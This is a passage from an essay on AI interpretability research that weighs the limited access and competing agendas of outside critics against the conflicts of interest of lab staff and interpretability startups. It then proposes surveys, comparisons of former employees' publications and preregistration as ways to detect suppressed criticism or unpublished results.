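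### What critics give up by staying outside

Independence can make criticism less reliable, mainly because outsiders have less access to models. Kantamneni and colleagues worked with open models of between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and labs can reply that results on such models may not hold for the most capable ones. Google DeepMind doesn't think research on tiny language models is likely to be useful, because it is too easy to study quirks that don't generalise. A model with 9 billion parameters isn't tiny, but an outsider can't show that the same result holds in Gemini or Claude.

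Data can be just as hard to get. The slight advantage that Anthropic reported for SAE classifiers might have come from one of the few datasets on which SAEs do better, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this without the dataset. Outsiders also can't exactly repeat the experiment behind Google DeepMind's negative result, because Smith and colleagues included an internal chat dataset in their test on unfamiliar requests.

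Outsiders also can't see what the labs don't publish. Critics will overestimate the tools if a lab tries interpretability on ten problems and publishes only the three successes, and underestimate them if it keeps its most useful applications secret for commercial reasons. Segerie once argued that interpretability seemed to have no known use in deployed language models, but a company that had found one might not have said so. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has early access to new models and, as Google DeepMind points out, can read private data from their training. Outside critics usually start work after the easiest discoveries have been made.

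Access to models is also a problem for lab staff, though a smaller one, because working at a lab gives them access only to that company's models. Google DeepMind's researchers ran into this limit with OpenAI's Codex models.

These limits affect some criticisms much more than others. Anyone can point out that a paper has no baseline. An outsider can also show that a technique fails on an open model, which is enough to refute a claim that it always works. But a critic who says that interpretability contributes nothing to a lab's model release decisions needs evidence from meetings and documents that only insiders have seen. The critics most willing to allege safety-washing also lack the access to prove it, and insiders who could prove it may be bound by contracts that forbid them from doing so.

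Critics outside the labs often have their own programmes to promote. Hendrycks wants more representation engineering, Segerie wanted more work on governance, and Redwood now works largely on ways to control models that might be untrustworthy. These compete with interpretability for money and recruits. Critics should prefer the approach they think is best, so this isn't a reason to dismiss them. But independence from a lab doesn't make them neutral, and Segerie and Hendrycks have both been much harder on interpretability's results than on those of the alternatives.

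The same caution applies to defenders of the field who work outside the frontier labs. Interpretability startups sell the promise that looking inside models is useful. Goodfire, which helped to organise the meeting for which Christopher Potts wrote his reply to sceptics, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Tom McGrath, who answered Google DeepMind's negative results by defending unsupervised methods, is one of Goodfire's founders. His argument about discovery is good regardless of who makes it, and a startup whose tools failed would eventually lose its customers. Until then, its staff have a more direct financial stake in the field's reputation than Google's do, because Google's business would barely suffer if SAEs turned out to be useless.

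### Telling silence from selection

An anonymous survey would be the simplest way to find out whether lab staff hold opinions that they don't publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of interpretability researchers at universities think the field does more harm than good, and that 2% of those at the labs have ever said so in public. If 20% of the lab researchers agree anonymously, employment is keeping them quiet. If only 2% agree, people who hold that view aren't joining the labs, or aren't staying. A result of 10% would suggest both. The survey should also include lab staff who work on other things, since selection into interpretability teams can't explain their silence.

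What former employees publish offers another test. In 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from their agreements not to criticise the company. Anyone could search what those people published in the two years before and after, and count how often they criticised the company's safety research. A sharp rise would suggest that the agreements had kept them quiet, though publicity around the agreements might have caused some of it. Google's change will eventually allow a cleaner comparison, because people hired under the new terms will be free to criticise the company after they leave, while earlier contracts still contain the ban. The two groups will differ less if former staff trust the promise not to enforce it.

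Neither method would detect results that a company refuses to publish. To find those, researchers would need internal records of which papers the company delayed or rejected, and would have to check whether it did so more often when the results were unfavourable. Labs could also register their interpretability experiments publicly before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Anyone could then see which experiments had never produced a published result and ask why.
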